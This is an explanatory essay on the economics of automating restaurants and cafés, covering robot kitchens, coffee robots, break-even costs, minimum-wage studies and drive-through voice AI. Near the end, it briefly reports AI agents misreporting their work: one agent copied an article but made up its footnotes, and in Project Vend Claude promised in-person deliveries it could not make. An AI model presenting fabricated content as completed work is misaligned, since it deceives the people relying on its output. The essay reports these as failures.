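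Wonder opened its own version, the Infinite Makeline, at a Manhattan site in September 2026. According to company figures reported in Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026), the machine makes up to 500 bowls an hour from 68 ingredients and finishes an average order in under three minutes. A bowl can pass through the machine more than once for complicated recipes, so six of Wonder's brands can share it. Employees still add the final touches to each order.

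Wonder also reports 99.99% uptime, which would mean about four seconds of stoppage in a 12-hour day. Clearing a single blocked dispenser would take longer than that, so Wonder must be excluding refilling, cleaning and small faults that don't stop the line. Wonder hasn't published how many times a day someone has to help the machine, which would be a better guide to staffing needs.

Lore's plans show how loosely companies use the word "automated". Restaurant Business' *With Spyce acquisition, Wonder takes big step toward more automation* reports that he intends to have a "fully automated" prototype restaurant by early 2027. In the same interview, he said that people would still clean and stock the robots, and perhaps open packages or put a steak in a pan. He imagined a worker putting together a burger, bun, lettuce and tomato delivered by a conveyor. That is partial automation, though it could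 be very productive. Lore expects each site to sell three times as much food with the same number of employees, which would cut the labour in each meal by two-thirds.

He told Gerut that three people can run all 26 of Wonder's brands late at night, with one answering the hotline, one finishing the dishes and one dealing with the delivery drivers. Two of the three therefore do no cooking. The bowl machine can't be the reason the crew is so small, because it was not yet in any Wonder kitchen. It is more likely that Wonder needs few people because it cooks many brands in one kitchen and prepares much of the food elsewhere.

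The machines are spreading, but more slowly than their owners predicted. In 2023 Sweetgreen's chief executive, Jonathan Neman, expected all of its restaurants to be automated within five years. The chain had 205 restaurants that year, and by June 2026, according to Lore, 32 were automated. Wonder originally planned 50 to 100 installations in 2027, but by September 2026 it was promising "tens of locations".

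Sweetgreen made a large profit on the sale of Spyce and can still buy the equipment at cost plus about 5%, while Wonder now pays to develop it, according to Restaurant Business. The sale was not prompted by a failure of the machine. The chain had other troubles by then. For 2026, it forecast falling sales at existing restaurants and a restaurant-level margin of no more than 14.7%. It planned only about 13 net new restaurants, half of them with the Infinite Kitchen, and Sweetgreen (2026), an August filing, still listed plans to buy more machines. Most of its restaurants don't have one, so the fall in the margin isn't evidence that the machine loses money, but it does show that a chain can own a good machine and still lack the money to install it.

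### Three kinds of noodles

A restaurant can also change its menu to suit the machine. A noodle restaurant that began trial operations in Beijing in August 2026 offers just three dishes, two with beef and one with mushrooms. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing's robot noodle restaurant begins trial* (2026), customers order by scanning a code at the table. One machine mixes flour and water, then presses and cuts the dough. The noodles cook automatically, dispensers add broth and toppings, and robot arms put the bowl on a wheeled robot that takes it to the table. The process takes a little over three minutes.

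A short menu makes automation much easier, because the machine needs only one kind of dough and a few toppings. Even so, the noodle-making equipment went through five generations from about 2017, as engineers adjusted the flour, pressure and speed.

The restaurant has automated nearly all of its cooking and serving, but staff still restock ingredients, watch the equipment, make drinks and clear the tables. The equipment's developer is testing humanoid robots for carrying things and collecting used dishes, tasks that a shorter menu does little to simplify.

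### Restaurants that closed

Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, was built around an industrial robot arm that prepared its dishes. A month after it opened, its president told Fortune (2024) that no employees had left and that starting pay was $25 an hour. Kernel closed within a year and came back as Counter Service, a sandwich shop that relies more on people. Kernel also had an unusual menu and high wages, so its closure doesn't establish whether the robot was the problem. However, the owners' decision to bring back more human work suggests that the arm wasn't worth keeping at the centre of the business.

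Other well-known ventures changed direction or closed. Zume, which used robots to help make pizzas, gave up pizza for compostable packaging in 2020 and shut down in 2023. Miso Robotics bought the rights to Zume's technology in 2026 to enter the pizza business, according to QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026). Creator, a San Francisco restaurant with a machine that assembled whole burgers, has also closed.

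Eatsa looked the most automated. Customers ordered quinoa bowls on a tablet and collected them from glass-fronted compartments without meeting an employee, but people were cooking behind the wall. Like McDonald's in Fort Worth, Eatsa had automated the work that customers see. It eventually closed its restaurants and began supplying technology to other chains.

These cases are too few and too different to give a failure rate for robot restaurants. A restaurant can also close because of its rent or its recipes even if its machine works well. Still, the cases show that it is risky to treat an opening as evidence of success, since the first reports on Kernel came when it had barely begun operating.

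### Moving the work to a factory

Some restaurants have food prepared before it reaches their kitchens, which moves the work to where it is easiest to automate. Sweetgreen began receiving some of its dressings ready-made, and Wonder prepares much of its food in a central kitchen.

Chef Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents AI-guided robot arms to factories that fill meal trays. According to PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026), the company says its arms have handled more than 120 million servings. One customer, Café Spice, doubled or tripled the output of each line and cut the excess food in its trays by 67%. Another, Amy's Kitchen, reported a 17% gain in labour productivity. These are claims by the supplier and its customers, but they describe regular production on a far larger scale than any restaurant robot has reached.

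The robot's job is easier in a factory because the work varies less. Trays arrive in nearly the same position, and the arm can put the same rice in thousands of them before the recipe changes. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to set up an arm for a new ingredient. That adds less than a third of a second per tray over 4,000 trays, but four minutes per portion in a café that sells only five portions of the dish. The factory also has no customers walking past, and one technician on site can look after many robots.

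The productivity figure is a better measure of labour savings than the output figures. A 17% gain means that Amy's Kitchen needs about 15% fewer hours of labour to make the same amount of food. Doubling a line's output doesn't necessarily halve the labour per unit of food, because the line may need more people to feed it, pack the trays and move them.

A central factory also leaves some work at the restaurant, where someone has to receive the trays, heat the food and throw away the packaging. Moving the chopping and portioning out of a café would shorten the 120 minutes of food preparation in the invented shift, but would do little to reduce the 140 minutes of cleaning. The approach suits food that keeps well for a few hours or days, but not a latte, which has to be made on the spot.

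### An hour a day for the robot barista

Coffee robots are the real machines most like the one in the invented café. In June 2023 a reporter, Pastis, visited Botbar, a Brooklyn coffee shop with a two-armed robot called ADAM that cost roughly $200,000. Customers ordered on a touchscreen, and the robot made their drinks in a few minutes. It worked smoothly, though Pastis had to add his own milk (Pastis 2023, *An egg-shaped coffee-serving robot is competing with Brooklyn's baristas*).

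Botbar still planned to employ a handful of people to help customers and make food in the kitchen. One employee told Pastis that the robot needed cleaning and assistance. The shop had a "Help Wanted" sign in the window, and its co-owner said that finding staff was a bigger problem than the robot: "If we don't have anyone, there is nothing we can do." Anyone he hired would also have to help look after an expensive machine.

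*The robot cafe servicing checklist*, from the supplier Rozum Robotics, allows about 60 minutes a day for upkeep of the company's coffee robot, before a new shift begins. A person cleans the grinder, empties the waste water, drip trays and trash, and wipes the glass, then refills the beans, milk, syrup and cups and orders a few test drinks. Only one of the 16 items on the list, the coffee machine's cleaning program, is mostly automated, and someone has to press the button to start it.

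Rozum says the robot can make 400 drinks in 24 hours. At that volume, an hour of upkeep comes to nine seconds of human time per drink. At the invented café's 100 drinks, it would be 36 seconds, compared with the three and a half minutes a barista spends on each drink there, so the robot would clearly save labour.

The claim that the robot needs attention only once a day is doubtful for a busy shop. Its bean container holds 6 kg, and a double espresso usually takes about 18 grams, so the beans would run out after some 330 drinks. If 400 customers all ordered lattes with 200 ml of milk, the robot would use 80 litres, which somebody would have to carry in. The 60-minute estimate also covers only routine work, not customers' spills, refunds or repairs. A shop that serves food or has tables needs staff for those too.

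A quiet coffee point in an office lobby can avoid most of these extras. It can sell only drinks in paper cups, rely on the building's cleaners for the floor and close when it breaks down. One person could look after several of them in a day. This may be the closest robot baristas come to running without a worker on site, and it's possible partly because they offer less than a café does.

### Checkouts and shelves

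Self-checkout has brought a similar change to shops. The machine adds up the bill and takes the payment, but the customer does the scanning. Meyersohn reports that self-checkout has not caused job losses in retail, and that some chains lost more goods to customers' mistakes and shoplifting with self-checkout than with human cashiers. Cashiers had prevented some of those losses by handling every item, though this task may never have been in their job description.

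Checkout-free stores try to get rid of scanning as well. In the best-known system, Amazon's Just Walk Out, cameras and shelf sensors register what each customer takes, and the customer leaves without stopping to pay. Amazon still used people to review some of the video, and in 2024 it began replacing the system in its larger Fresh supermarkets with shopping carts that scan the goods. Even when the sensors work perfectly, they replace only the checkout, and employees still have to fill the shelves, clean the floor and deal with breakages.

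Shelf-scanning robots take over a smaller part of the work. They drive along the aisles and use cameras to look for empty spaces, misplaced goods and wrong prices. An employee then has to fetch the stock and put it on the shelf, which takes far longer than noticing that it is missing. In 2020, Walmart ended its contract with Bossa Nova Robotics, which supplied such robots. A shop can often get the same information at very little cost from its sales records or from employees who are already walking the aisles to pick online orders.

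## When replacing the remaining human work pays

A machine can work well and still cost more than the labour it saves. Let *C* be its monthly cost, which covers the rent (or the purchase price spread over its working life), repairs, software and any remote help. Staff spend *U* hours a month loading and cleaning it, and it removes *H* paid hours. If an hour of labour costs the employer *w*, the machine pays for itself when

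C + wU < wH, or H > C/w + U

In 2022 the Seattle company Picnic rented out a station that puts toppings on up to 100 pizzas an hour. It cost $4,500 a month on a 36-month contract, according to Slashdot's *Meet Two Startups Bringing Robots to Restaurants*, which reposts a Seattle Times story. If labour costs $20 an hour, the station has to replace 225 paid hours a month, or 7.5 a day, to cover its rent. If staff spend half an hour a day cleaning and refilling it, it has to replace eight hours a day, a full shift.

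If a person takes two minutes to top a pizza, which is a guess, 7.5 hours of work is 225 pizzas a day. The station could make those in two and a quarter hours and would be idle for the rest of the day. A pizzeria that sells 50 pizzas a day would pay $150 a day in rent to save 100 minutes of work worth $33. Even a pizzeria that sells 225 a day saves nothing if the person who used to add the toppings has to stay to answer the phone.

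An hour of labour costs more than the wage, because employers also pay payroll taxes and have to replace people who leave. Estimates of the cost of replacing one worker range from about $2,700 to $5,864. Rogelberg cites the lower figure in her article on Flippy, and *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the higher one for a fast-food restaurant. For a job of 30 hours a week that changes hands 1.5 times a year, turnover adds between $2.60 and $5.60 an hour. A worker paid $15 or $16 an hour can therefore easily cost $20.

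### What the machines cost

Cheaper robot arms don't necessarily make robots cheaper for restaurants. Flippy, the frying robot, rented for $3,500 a month in 2022, plus $5,000 for installation (Fortune, 2022). By 2026 the rent was about $5,000 a month. Over roughly the same period, Miso's chief executive told Rogelberg, the cost of making an arm fell by 80% from $80,000. That would put an arm at $16,000, little more than three months' rent, so most of the rent must pay for other things, such as software and service.

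He also said that Flippy costs less than an equivalent human worker. At a wage of $20 an hour, that is true only if the restaurant would otherwise pay someone to fry for more than eight hours a day, every day of the month.

Simpler machines cost much less. The American dealer RobotLAB offers the ChefBot, a cooking station for stir-fries, noodles and sauces, for $43,000 or $902 a month. It also advertises a serving robot at $850 a month and says a restaurant will save about $2,000 a month in labour. RobotLAB gets that figure by assuming that the robot removes three to five paid hours a day at $18 an hour, and a buyer would need to find out whether it does.

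General-purpose robots now cost about as much as kitchen equipment. Humanoid robots sell for around $19,000 to more than $100,000, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026). PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics took preorders in July, at $7,999 or $449 a month, for a home robot that folds laundry and tidies rooms.

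| Machine | Monthly cost | Paid hours it must remove per day at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Flippy | $5,000 | 8.3 |
| Picnic pizza station (2022) | $4,500 | 7.5 |
| $100,000 humanoid, over three years | $2,778 | 4.6 |
| ChefBot | $902 | 1.5 |
| Serving robot | $850 | 1.4 |
| $19,000 humanoid, over three years | $528 | 0.9 |
| Weave home robot | $449 | 0.7 |

The table leaves out the cost of upkeep and of any repairs the price doesn't include. It also doesn't show whether the machine can do the work. Nobody has shown the Weave robot running a café, and despite its low price, it won't cover its cost unless it can remove 45 minutes of paid work a day.

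Slow robots need to work long hours to pay off. Over three years, a $100,000 humanoid costs $93 a day. If it worked as fast as a person for eight hours a day, it would cost under $12 for each hour of human work it replaced. At a quarter of human speed, it would replace only two hours of human work in that time, at $46 an hour. To bring that below $20 an hour, it would have to work almost 19 hours a day, and a small café doesn't have enough work that can wait until night. If the robot did only the invented café's 140 minutes of cleaning per shift, it would cost $40 for each human hour replaced. A $19,000 humanoid with the same abilities would cost less than $8 for each hour.

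An hourly price can mean very little without the hours of use and a list of what it includes. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) contrasts that claim with a public filing that implies about $51 an hour on a single shift. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) prices a humanoid cleaner at €26 an hour, more than many café workers cost.

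Large restaurants can spread the cost over more sales. Sweetgreen's Infinite Kitchen cost about half a million dollars to develop and install, and the company expected it to raise a restaurant's profit margin by seven percentage points (Rogelberg, 2024, *Restaurant robots are the 'vanguard of automation,' top analyst says*). At a restaurant with $2 million in annual sales, that increase is worth $140,000 a year, so the machine pays for itself in under four years. At one with $700,000 in sales, recovering the cost would take more than ten years. Part of the gain may come from selling more, since restaurants with the machine reported 10% higher ticket sales than others nearby. The break-even formula leaves out extra sales, so a buyer should add the profit on them to the wages saved.

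### What removing the last worker is worth

In the hypothetical café, the machines for orders and drinks save one worker's wages, which are $4,800 a month for 30 eight-hour shifts at $20 an hour. The robots that cook, clean and restock save another $4,800, but only if the café no longer needs its last worker.

The café would still need a visiting contractor and an on-call worker shared with nearby cafés, who together would cost about $2,800 a month at this wage. That leaves $2,000 a month for all the robots that replace the last worker, including repairs and remote helpers. This budget would cover four robots at Weave's price, but not a $100,000 humanoid.

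The $2,000 must also cover the robot's mistakes. A robot that caused one $200,000 allergic reaction every 10,000 shifts, as in the earlier example, would cost an average of $600 a month in claims, nearly a third of the budget. An insurer with little experience of such robots might charge more than that.

A better mopping robot could save the café up to $2,000 a month in wages if mopping is the last task that keeps a worker on site, but almost nothing in wages if the worker is still needed for other tasks. A restaurant with ten people on shift has less reason to automate all the work, because removing the last worker saves only a tenth of its original labour.

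### Why high accuracy costs so much

An AI system that can do a task may still cost more to build than it saves. Rogelberg describes an example from a 2024 study by researchers at MIT and IBM. A bakery has five workers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time inspecting the goods by eye. Automating the inspection would save about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to develop and maintain the AI.

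Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extend this kind of calculation to a choice of how much of a task to automate. In their model, a firm picks the accuracy *a* that minimises

cost = [δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)] × wτY + κ(a, Y)

The task requires *Y* decisions, each taking a person *τ* hours at wage *w*. AI could do a share *δ* of the work, and at accuracy *a* it saves a fraction *r(a)* of the labour in that share. Building and running the AI costs *κ*.

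The researchers measure the labour saved by how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a cashier needs three yes-or-no questions to identify which of eight equally common pastries a customer has picked. If a camera narrows it down to two pastries, one question is left, and the AI has done two-thirds of the work. The researchers assume that the cashier's time falls in proportion, based on psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. This may overstate the time saved in a shop, where the cashier would have to look at the pastry either way.

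Further gains in accuracy cost more because each addition of data or computing power helps less than the one before. In the estimates for telling apart 1,000 categories, the part of the error that depends on training data falls with the square root of the amount of data. Halving that part of the error takes four times as many examples, and cutting it by 90% takes 100 times as many.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect by comparing two AI systems. The larger has four times the training data, five times the training steps and 20 times the model size of the smaller. On a task with two categories, the larger system raises the labour saved from 80% to only 91%. On a task with 500 categories, it raises the labour saved from 35% to 75%, so the extra spending is more worthwhile, but a quarter of the work remains.

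Partial automation can be the cheapest choice when the cost of AI climbs steeply as it takes over more of a task. In the invented example below, the AI's cost rises this way, and the task costs a shop $30,000 a year in labour.

| Labour saved | Cost of the AI | Total cost, one shop | Cost per shop, 10 sharing | Cost per shop, 20 sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
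| 80% | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,600 | $6,300 |
| 95% | $15,000 | $16,500 | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| 100% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

A shop that pays for its own AI should automate only 80% of the task. Ten shops that share the cost should automate 95%, and twenty should automate the whole task. A 90% fall in the price of AI would justify as much automation in a single shop as sharing the cost with nine others.

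Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, using 420 tasks in 263 occupations and a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. If each firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms, most of them small, would automate nothing.

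The total rises to 96.7% if firms in the same narrow industry share a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares one for each task. In the economy-wide case, full automation alone accounts for 95.8%. Even then, the savings are less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

The paper concludes that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Its estimates support this only where firms can't share AI systems. The paper notes that sharing is already normal for language models. However, its estimate for economy-wide sharing is an upper limit, because it assumes that a given task is the same everywhere.

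### How far the result applies to robots

Li and colleagues separate AI from robotics, where the main limit has been what a machine can physically do. Robot foundation models blur that distinction because developers train them on data much as they train other AI models. Adding more data also brings similar diminishing returns, as Dyna found with video. But a robot company can spread its training costs over thousands of customers, so those costs are a weak reason to expect cafés to stop at partial automation. Training costs matter more if each kitchen needs its own fine-tuning.

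Unlike software, a robot arm can't serve cafés in two cities at once. Each café that rents a robot for $449 a month pays $5,388 a year, however many others use the same software. Each robot also needs someone or something to clean it.

Hardware may also get cheaper more slowly. Rogelberg cites a 2025 working paper by Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording, which found that robot costs are falling more slowly than AI software costs. In one comparison, the average price companies paid for language-model output fell by 75% in a year, while industrial robots were forecast in 2019 to become 50 to 60% cheaper over about six years. Miso's 80% drop in five years is faster than that forecast, but it is one company's figure for one arm.

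The model also assumes that a firm can buy labour by the minute, so if AI does 95% of a task, the firm pays a worker only for the other 5%. This is roughly right for a large office that can give its staff other work, but not for a small café that pays for whole shifts. A system that does nearly all the work is therefore less attractive to the café than the model implies, and one that does all of it is more attractive, provided that automating the last few percent doesn't cost more than the last worker's wage.

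### Higher minimum wages

A machine has to save fewer hours of work to cover its cost when wages are higher. The pizza station has to save 281 hours a month when labour costs $16 an hour, and 225 when it costs $20. Minimum-wage increases therefore help test whether restaurants automate more when labour costs more.

McDonald's restaurants were not more likely to install ordering kiosks where the minimum wage rose. For *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2021), Ashenfelter and Jurajda surveyed most of the chain's US restaurants by phone every year from 2016 to 2020. The share with touchscreen ordering rose from 20% in 2017 to 73% in 2020. They compared changes in restaurants where the minimum wage rose with changes in those where it didn't. Year by year, a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with a chance of getting kiosks that was about 1.7 percentage points lower, the opposite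 of what we would expect if higher wages encouraged automation. Over the whole decade from 2010, the link was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way.

The restaurants raised prices instead. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4%, enough to cover most or all of the extra labour cost. The kiosk result may reflect a national rollout that reached most restaurants within three years, regardless of local wages, so it is weaker evidence about an independent owner's decision to buy a robot.

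Factories do seem to adopt more robots when the minimum wage is higher. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) linked records of robot imports to US census data on manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2021, and compared similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. That is a modest effect where robots are rare. If one plant in 100 would otherwise have adopted robots, about one additional plant in every 1,250 would do so. Factories could also buy robots that already worked, which most restaurants still can't.

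A larger shock came in April 2024, when California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Economists disagree about how the increase affected jobs.

| Study | Method | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues | Compares fast-food employment with an estimate of what it would have been without the increase | Not given | Down 1.5 to 3% after one year and about 3.5% after two |
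| Dube | 32 estimates from two official datasets | Up about 7% | Roughly 2% down to 2% up |
| Reich | Payroll data, job postings and phone locations | Up 11% a week | No reduction |

The estimate of job losses comes from *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025). In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) found that the estimate shrank almost to zero when he weighted the comparison states to match California's earlier trend. Rogelberg's article on the minimum wage increase includes results from Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley. Pay rose by much less than 25% because many restaurants already paid more than the old minimum.

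None of these three estimates measures automation. A 3.5% fall would be less than one job in a restaurant with 20 workers, and shorter opening hours or fewer new branches could cause it without any machines. Customers also paid for part of the wage increase through higher prices, which Reich found rose by 1.5%. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) estimates an increase of 3.3 to 3.6% for all restaurant food in four California metropolitan areas, relative to 17 areas elsewhere.

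The most direct account of machines comes from Stephen Owen's team at UC Santa Cruz, which interviewed owners and managers representing more than 100 California franchise restaurants and looked at their records. The university's *Exploring the potential impacts of California's minimum wage for fast food workers* (2026) reports that labour hours at 18 McDonald's restaurants fell by nearly 12%, and that the Burger King, McDonald's and Taco Bell franchises in the study had all invested in kiosks. Some were also testing AI voice ordering and automated dishwashing. Owen thinks the wage increase sped this up. He may be right, but the account describes no comparison with restaurants outside California, and most McDonald's restaurants had kiosks four years before the increase.

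Higher pay can also weaken the case for a robot, because fewer people quit. Dube's estimates imply that the number of workers leaving fell by between 12% and 29%. An owner who wanted a robot mainly because workers kept leaving the fry station would have less need for one.

### Customers who want a barista

Artly, another Seattle company, runs coffee shops where a robot arm makes the espresso drinks. Its chief executive said each shop needs one employee where an ordinary shop would need two or three, according to Slashdot. At $20 an hour and eight hours a day, employing one or two fewer people saves $4,800 to $9,600 a month before the cost of the robot.

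Customers were curious about Artly's robot barista at first, but it was slower than a human, and one founder said that people expect a person to serve them at a coffee shop. Artly turned to shopping malls and office buildings instead of ordinary cafés. This is one company's experience from 2022, and we can't tell from it whether customers wanted human contact, which a faster robot wouldn't provide, or were impatient with the slow service.

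Lost customers can use up the savings quickly. In the hypothetical café, a drink sells for $5 and uses about $1 of ingredients. If one customer in five went elsewhere, the café would sell 20 fewer drinks a shift and lose $2,400 a month, more than the $2,000 it had left to spend on replacing its last worker.

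## What language models suggest about robots

Café robots have a short record, but language models have been doing office work for several years, and their progress is a large part of why people expect robots to improve quickly. But even the offices that use language models most are still only partly automated, and the models progressed quickly partly because office work doesn't require handling objects.

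### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has measured how much of its own research its agents can do. An agent is a program that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished delegated tasks with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

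| Work given to agents | Finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% (August to October) |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so part of the gain could come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

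A success rate of 46% is useful in an office because failed attempts are easy to discard. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. If a researcher set four agents on the same task and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed 91% of the time, and the researcher could delete the other attempts. The real figure would be lower because agents built on the same model often fail in the same way. A café that made lattes this way would need four machines and would have to pour out the extra drinks.

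The agents are also expensive. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 in list prices, which is 20 times what the invented café pays its last worker for a shift.

People still do much of the work around the agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported earlier figures showing that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the human role in coming up with ideas seems to be shrinking too.

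Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains why a job can continue after AI is able to do its tasks. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to get AI agents to do three pieces of his work and forecast when they would manage each one. His latest forecast was around early 2029, but he expected to keep his job for some years after that, because whenever AI takes over one task, something else becomes the bottleneck. For example, if a model writes better podcast questions than the staff do, the host still has to think of good follow-ups during the recording.

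Models have improved a lot since he ran those tests, but one of his results is still a useful warning. The agents did worst at moving a finished article and its footnotes from one website to another, a tedious job that any office worker could do. One agent copied the text but made up the footnotes. Roboticists call this pattern *Moravec's paradox*: machines are often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. Language models' new ability to prove theorems is therefore weak evidence that robots will soon be able to mop.

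### Taking orders by voice

The most visible use of language models in restaurants is taking drive-through orders. McDonald's tried this with IBM in more than 100 restaurants but ended the test in 2024 after videos of botched orders spread online, according to Sataua (2026) in *Who's taking your fast-food order?*. ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) reported that the chain was trying again by June 2026. McDonald's says its new voice system, Archy, is accurate more than 90% of the time. The US rollout is due to start in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

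Taco Bell kept expanding its use of AI order-takers despite its doubts. In July 2024, more than 100 of its restaurants used them (Morris, 2024, *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*). A year later, over 500 did, and customers were complaining about glitches and playing pranks, with one ordering 18,000 cups of water. The company's technology chief said it was considering which tasks the AI could handle and which needed staff, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. By July 2026, more than 890 restaurants had the technology (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*).

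Mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, provide a check on the companies' claims. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study*, they made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The AI took at least part of the order on 92 visits and completed 77 of those orders (84%), leaving staff to finish about 16%. In the 2025 study, employees stepped in on 22% of AI orders, ranging from 3% at Bojangles to 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. The 2026 visits did not include Bojangles, so the improvement at the other chains was probably larger than the totals suggest.

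PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) gives a much lower figure, citing QSR Magazine for the statement that AI completed 40% of orders at the same three chains without employee help. That doesn't match Intouch Insight's counts, since 77 orders are 64% even of all 120 visits.

Shoppers received the right order on 90.8% of the AI visits, up from 82.5% in 2025 and compared with an average of 89.3% for all 13 chains in the main study. The margin of error for 120 visits is about five points either way, so restaurants with AI order-takers are roughly as accurate as those without. Ordering from the AI took a little more effort, however, and nearly three in ten shoppers repeated part of their order.

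The AI made almost no difference to speed. Visits took 5 minutes and 14 seconds on average, against 5 minutes and 15 seconds at the same chains in the main study, probably because customers spend most of that time waiting for food or for the car in front. These figures also don't measure hours of labour. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that workers at restaurants with the technology no longer have to take every order over a headset and are quitting less. That could save Taco Bell money even if it employs as many people as before.

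The orders that AI can't finish are much easier to deal with than a robot's failures, because a person can finish them just by talking. If a restaurant takes 100 drive-through orders a shift and 16 need a person for a minute each, a remote helper who is busy 60% of the time could cover 18 such restaurants, in any city. Since January, Checkers & Rally's, whose AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, has halved the share of orders that need the crew, according to PYMNTS.

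### What customers say they want

*Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research firm Metrigy found that about 80% of consumers prefer a human order-taker to an AI agent. Businesses thought about 40% of consumers preferred AI, but the true figure was about 22%. Chick-fil-A has decided to keep people taking orders at the speaker for the sake of hospitality.

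These preferences may not change what people buy. Overall satisfaction was 94.2% on Intouch Insight's AI visits and 93.8% in its main study. Someone who would rather talk to a person may still be happy with a quick and correct order from a machine. Metrigy also found that the share preferring AI rose by more than four points from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

Companies outside the restaurant industry have also reversed course on automating customer service. In early 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant.

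The worst failures come when a customer can't reach a person. Alex Susskind, who studies restaurant operations at Cornell University, told Sataua about trying to order one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain, from an AI phone assistant that kept treating the order as two pizzas. He eventually went to the restaurant, where employees told him the system had a bug. Staff still had to handle the exception, but at the counter instead of over the phone.

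### A model as shop manager

Some companies have let a model run a shop while people do the physical work. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its Claude model ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, filled the fridge and the baskets when Claude asked them to. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave too many discounts. At one point it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

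The commercial failures were mistakes of judgement, which better models and tools can reduce. Later in 2025, after Anthropic had upgraded both, the project's shops mostly stopped losing money, but they still needed someone to fill the fridge.

Restaurant chains are also automating parts of management. McDonald's new system, ArchIQ, takes orders, tracks stock, monitors equipment and weighs bags before customers receive them. Burger King has tested Patty, a headset assistant that uses OpenAI's technology to help crews and detect words that suggest friendliness. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as calling these words "one of many signals" for managers. Such software could reduce an owner's hours without replacing any workers on a shift.

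Exposure scores reflect the same division between information and physical work. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. They found no exposed tasks for dishwashers or short-order cooks. In the invented café, the clearest candidates for exposure are taking orders and payment, which takes 200 minutes, or about a fifth of the shift, and deciding what to buy when restocking.

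A low score means that a chatbot can't do the work. It doesn't measure what robots can do, so it isn't evidence that cooks' jobs are safe. Scoring the same jobs for robots would nearly reverse the order, with dishwashing high and handling complaints low.

### Two forecasts, 40 years apart

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon robots will catch up. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra considers it more likely than not that "self-sufficient AI" will exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

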